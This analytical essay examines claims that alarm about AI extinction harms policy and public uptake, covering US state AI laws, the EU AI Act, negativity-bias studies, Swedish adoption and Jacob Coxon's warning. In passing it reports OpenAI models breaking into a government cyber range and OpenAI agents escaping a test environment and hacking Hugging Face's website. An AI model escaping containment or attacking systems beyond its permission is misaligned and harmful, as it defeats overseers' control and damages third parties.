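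Sundin's claim of "very few actual problems" has held up less well than his scepticism about extinction. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access. The result measures a capability rather than a harm, so the strict form of the seat-belt test would exclude it. A regulator applying that test would have to wait for a real attack, the equivalent of road deaths. Measured capabilities are firmer grounds for legislation than speculation, and they are available sooner than casualty figures.

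### The cost of delay

Sundin argues that a halt would have deprived the world of advances such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The example doesn't fit the pause letter, which covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. AlphaFold is a much smaller, specialised system, and DeepMind had already published its best-known version in 2021.

His argument about investment is better. Once governments have stopped one kind of AI, investors in other kinds have to wonder whether theirs will be stopped next, and for how long. The GM case partly supports this, because a seed company that applied for EU approval in 1999 could not have known whether it would wait one year or five. No AI pause took place, so nobody can measure how much investment one would have deterred.

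Whether a pause would save lives overall depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much the pause would lower the risk of extinction. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year, so if AI beyond GPT-4 would eventually prevent one death in a hundred, a six-month delay would lead to some 300,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.004 percentage points. Häggström himself is wary of calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The more practical difficulty is that a pause might not lower the risk at all, for instance if laboratories in other countries continued development.

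Häggström has argued with Sundin about this in the Swedish press. According to a summary by FUF, a Swedish global development association, Häggström called for agreements to slow the pace and complained that Sundin assumed Chinese companies would be less willing than American ones to cooperate in avoiding disaster. The complaint is fair, but an agreement would need a way to verify that everyone was complying.

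### The laws that followed

Extinction warnings reached legislators. In his autumn 2023 Stratechery newsletter essay *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, Ben Thompson quotes the policy analyst Gregory Allen on the Center for AI Safety's statement. Allen thought it "really difficult to overstate" the effect in Washington of company heads comparing their own product to nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. Sundin, who has quoted Thompson in this debate, contrasts the order with the early internet, which grew up largely without advance rules. The internet is a favourable example for him because most of its early failures were local and people could repair them afterwards. The order mainly required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government, and it did not stop anyone from building anything. President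 Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, so it proved far easier to undo than the GM freeze.

American states have since gone further. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe three state laws on the most capable models. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) covers a much more drastic federal bill.

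| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
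| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress in September 2026, not passed | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development |

None of the three state laws halts training, and New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fear of catastrophe clearly influenced them. The California legislature defined catastrophic risk to include a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. But the resulting rules are mild, and the published frameworks are close to the shared safety protocols that Sundin supported in his answer to the pause letter. Incident reports also partly address his complaint that nobody knows what to regulate, because legislators can learn from them. The laws add paperwork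 and legal risk, but these burdens are far smaller than those of a five-year freeze.

The EU's AI Act is a poor example of extinction panic for a different reason. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the pause letter, and built it around particular uses of AI such as recruitment and credit scoring. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during negotiations, and these have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which in the accompanying code of practice include loss of control. The Act may well be too burdensome, as many European companies complain, but most of the burden comes from the rules on ordinary uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

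The federal bill is much closer to what Sundin predicted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban a technology before it has done the harm they fear, and according to Reason, their list of precursor traits could cover systems already in use. Nobody has shown that Congress is close to passing the bill. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, will be a priority in the next Congress. If either ban became law, Sundin's warning would have much stronger support than the laws passed so far give it.

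## Does alarm about AI harm public understanding and discourage people?

Sundin's third claim is that pessimism about AI does damage even without bad laws. It assumes that news media favour bad news, that this tilts the debate about AI towards problems, that the public becomes afraid as a result, and that frightened people avoid tools that would help them. The evidence is good for the first step and weaker for the others.

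Sundin gave his latest full account of this in an AIAW Podcast interview on 2 October 2025. The Swedish Internet Foundation had just published a survey in which 39% of Swedes said they had used generative AI at least once in the past 12 months. Sundin thought this very low for a country that once led the world in computer and internet use. He admitted he had found no really good international comparison, because other countries surveyed different age groups at different times, but he still believed Sweden was well behind Denmark, Norway, Germany and France.

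He had been trying to explain the gap for about two years and offered several answers. One was complacency, since Swedes did so well out of the first wave of digitalisation that they may expect the next to happen by itself. Another was that almost every organisation he met through the government's AI Commission seemed to be waiting for a signal from somebody before it started. The last was fear, and he cited Tegmark's radio talk, which he said had reached two million listeners and "killed the entire humanity" within the first minute. "I don't think that helped," he said. This claim is much more modest than blaming Tegmark for Sweden's position, and it is probably the right one to test.

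Sundin's concern is partly political. He told the AIAW Podcast that he likes technology because it spreads power, and he worries about how much power people like Mark Zuckerberg already have. He thinks AI strengthens its owners but also anyone who uses it, so if most people hold back, the few who don't will pull further ahead. Someone who fears the AI companies could accept this argument and still think the technology is dangerous.

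### Free access for everyone

The AI Commission's answer was a reform called "AI for all", the part of its report that Sundin worked on most. It would give Swedes free access to the paid versions of AI tools for perhaps six or 12 months. Sundin wanted the platform to offer many tools, so that Swedish companies could launch products on it too. The reform was modelled on one from the late 1990s that subsidised home computers.

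Sundin credits the commission with meeting about 150 organisations, writing 75 proposals and finishing in nine or ten months, although it had 18, because so many people were waiting for it. He was less happy with its membership, which included the heads of Ericsson and Volvo, and thought that people from start-ups, or an artist, would have improved it. The government had also told the commission not to deal with schools. The larger disappointment is that organisations that had been waiting for the report were now waiting for the government. Sundin said free access "would have sent a strong message".

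The reform suits his second explanation better than his third. An offer from the state gives a clear signal to people who are waiting for one. It would do less for someone who believes AI may kill everyone, and who could already have tried a free version of ChatGPT. Sundin might reply that fear fades with use, which is plausible, but he gave no evidence for it.

### How far behind is Sweden?

By contrast, 35% of Swedish companies with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, according to *Forskaren: "Man sprinklar lite AI över bolaget och hoppas något ska hända"* (Gullström, 2026). The EU average was 20%, and only Denmark and Finland were ahead of Sweden.

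This doesn't refute the 39%, because a company presumably counts as a user even if most of its staff never use AI. But the managers who introduced AI in those companies heard the same warnings as everyone else. If alarm strongly discouraged adoption, it would be odd for Swedish businesses to rank near the top of the European table.

Gullström also offers a different explanation for reluctance to use AI at work. Petra von Rohr, who has served in the management of listed companies, says that employees have little to gain from making their own jobs unnecessary. If a personnel department hears that a new tool lets one person do 70% more and that the others can go home, nobody there will be keen to try it. These employees fear redundancy, and a less alarming debate about human extinction would not relieve that fear.

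How much people lose by avoiding AI is also uncertain. In June 2026, Sweden's National Institute of Economic Research looked at the industries that use AI most and found it too early to say whether productivity had changed much. National statistics don't yet support Sundin's claim that non-users are missing a great deal, though he may turn out to be right.

### Does bad news sell?

Sundin's claim about headlines is better supported. People tend to notice, select and react to bad news more than good news, which psychologists call negativity bias. The best test of this bias uses data from Upworthy, an American website that used to show visitors different headlines for the same story at random and count the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, the ones that met their criteria out of 22,743 run from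 2013 to 2015. They covered 53,699 headlines, which visitors had seen more than 205 million times.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The headlines competed for the same story, so the difference comes from the wording, not the events. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would add about three clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline. That difference is small, but an editor who makes that choice thousands of times a year would still notice it.

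Two details complicate Sundin's argument. Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet, as Warp News does, but its readers still preferred negative wording. Robertson and colleagues also found that sad words increased clicks while fearful words reduced them, contrary to their prediction. They suggest that fear may matter more for what people share in public than for what they read in private. Warnings of extinction are frightening, so the general finding about negative words doesn't show that such warnings attract readers.

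Stuart Soroka and colleagues (2019) measured physical reactions to news instead of clicks. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they showed BBC news stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries, including Sweden. On average, skin conductance and heart rate variability were higher during the negative stories. But the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that the bias was not statistically significant in every country and varied widely between people. The researchers concluded that positive news has a large audience too. That is encouraging for Warp News, though it also means that editors can't blame gloomy news entirely on human nature.

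### Who writes about AI in Sweden?

A preference for bad news doesn't prove that the Swedish debate about AI is unusually pessimistic. On the podcast, Sundin complained that people who discuss AI reflexively find an obstacle and declare that nobody can get past it. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, give some idea of how common pessimism was in one part of the debate. They collected opinion articles from leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023, kept the 74 that were really about AI, and had three academics sort them by the kind of risk central to the argument.

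| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Campaign groups and other non-profits | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 | 74 |

Bruinsma and colleagues published these totals. The columns and the academics' row add up to them, but the other rows add up to 16 for industry, 6 for joint authors, 9 for non-profits and 12 for politicians.

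Risk was central to 42 of the 74 articles, or 57%, which gives Sundin some support. Long-term risk, which includes hypothetical as well as existential dangers, was central to only 11. Academics wrote eight of those, and one mathematician wrote four. No computer scientists or politicians wrote any. This counts against Sundin's view that extinction had reached the top of the political agenda by the autumn of 2023, at least in Sweden. But opinion pages are only part of the debate, and one popular radio programme may reach more people than all 11 articles.

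### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Other critics of extinction warnings argue that the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru is a prominent advocate of this view, known as the distraction argument. Sundin can't easily use it, because he has written that AI had caused very few actual problems, but it bears on whether warnings damage public understanding.

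Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individuals. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks. Warnings of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which they still gave priority. Sundin can cite this as evidence that doomsday rhetoric makes people more worried, but it doesn't seem to make them forget about bias, misinformation or jobs.

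Attention may work differently in institutions than in individuals, because a regulator has a fixed number of staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institutional version of this argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

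They find little evidence for the first premise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives were powerful before anyone asked them about extinction. They also point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is out of date, since California now has SB 53. On the second premise, they reply that attention is not always fixed, but accept that some distraction is possible, for instance if a company talks only about abstract future systems and plays down current harm.

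They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but readers can check the reasoning, and it is mostly sound. It shows that the critics haven't proved their case, but it doesn't rule out distraction.

### Does alarm make people give up?

Some of the most useful evidence on discouragement comes from people who want the public to worry about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

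The authors offer three psychological explanations. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid progress feel unrealistic, and they engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The authors accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no reason to want this result.

Sundin could say that even campaigners now find doomsday rhetoric useless, but this helps his case less than it might seem to. If most people ignore the message, it is unlikely to be what keeps them from using AI. Failing to mobilise people is also different from driving them to despair, and we can't infer from either whether they use ChatGPT. Trippenbach and colleagues note that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet searches for "AI extinction" have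 stayed extremely low. That looks more like mild, settled unease than panic.

Frightening messages sometimes work. The same authors cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as one that moved the public. They think it worked because people remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. People have no comparable memory of an AI disaster, which may be why warnings about AI have had so little effect on behaviour of any kind.

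### Häggström on optimism and pessimism

Häggström takes the worry about discouragement seriously. In 2017 he called both optimism and pessimism distortions of the evidence. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (Häggström, June 2024), he asked which mistake would be worse. Too much optimism may lead decision-makers to press on with unsafe technology, while too much pessimism may cause researchers, politicians and the public to stop trying.

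Häggström's test case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, who announced in 2022 that he saw little hope of success. Häggström first thought this needlessly demoralising for the people working on the problem. He changed his mind after Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, published a scale of how hard it might be to make AI safe, from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo project, to impossible. Nobody knows where the problem falls on this scale, and the right precautions depend on the answer. An expert who privately expects the worst but publicly sounds hopeful makes everyone else's estimate less accurate. Häggström thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident but should still say what he believes.

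Häggström comes close to making one exception, for pessimism about cooperation. Such pessimism makes cooperation much harder, because a company or country that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back itself. Pessimism about the technical problem has little such effect. He criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, for ruling out Chinese restraint. A reader objected that China might want to avoid disaster and still race for fear of falling behind. Häggström agreed that the incentives conflict, but said there was too little evidence to assume the outcome.

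This turns Sundin's complaint against him. He is hopeful about the technology, and told the podcast that the future would be "definitely more to the utopia side", but Häggström has accused him of assuming that Chinese companies won't cooperate. If Häggström is right, Sundin's pessimism about cooperation is the one kind that can bring about what it predicts. Häggström's defence of frankness also has a limit. It applies only to experts who give honest estimates and state how uncertain they are, and a radio audience may need more help with that uncertainty than fellow researchers do.

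### Jacob Coxon's warning

The largest recent test came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said neither company was acting responsibly. The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Anthropic's head of alignment agreed that the danger was real and put its probability above 10% within a decade.

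Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for *Fortune*, objected that Coxon's warning was vague. He named no project to shut down, produced no documents and proposed no law. Forlini thought he was "more likely to create anxiety than change", and described a friend, an arts reporter, asking what to do about the coming apocalypse. Coxon had no answer to that question because he was mainly appealing to other AI researchers. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz went further and predicted that such fear would lead to "terrible policy". Sundin makes almost the same argument.

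The post's reach doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that extinction messages have little effect, because people can view a post without acting on it. Forlini also thinks it spread partly because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's website, which gave people something concrete to picture. She doesn't share the view that Coxon did more harm than good. He gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, and his example may make it easier for colleagues to speak. Sundin would like to hear less about extinction, but she wants insiders to say more and to provide evidence that a regulator could use.
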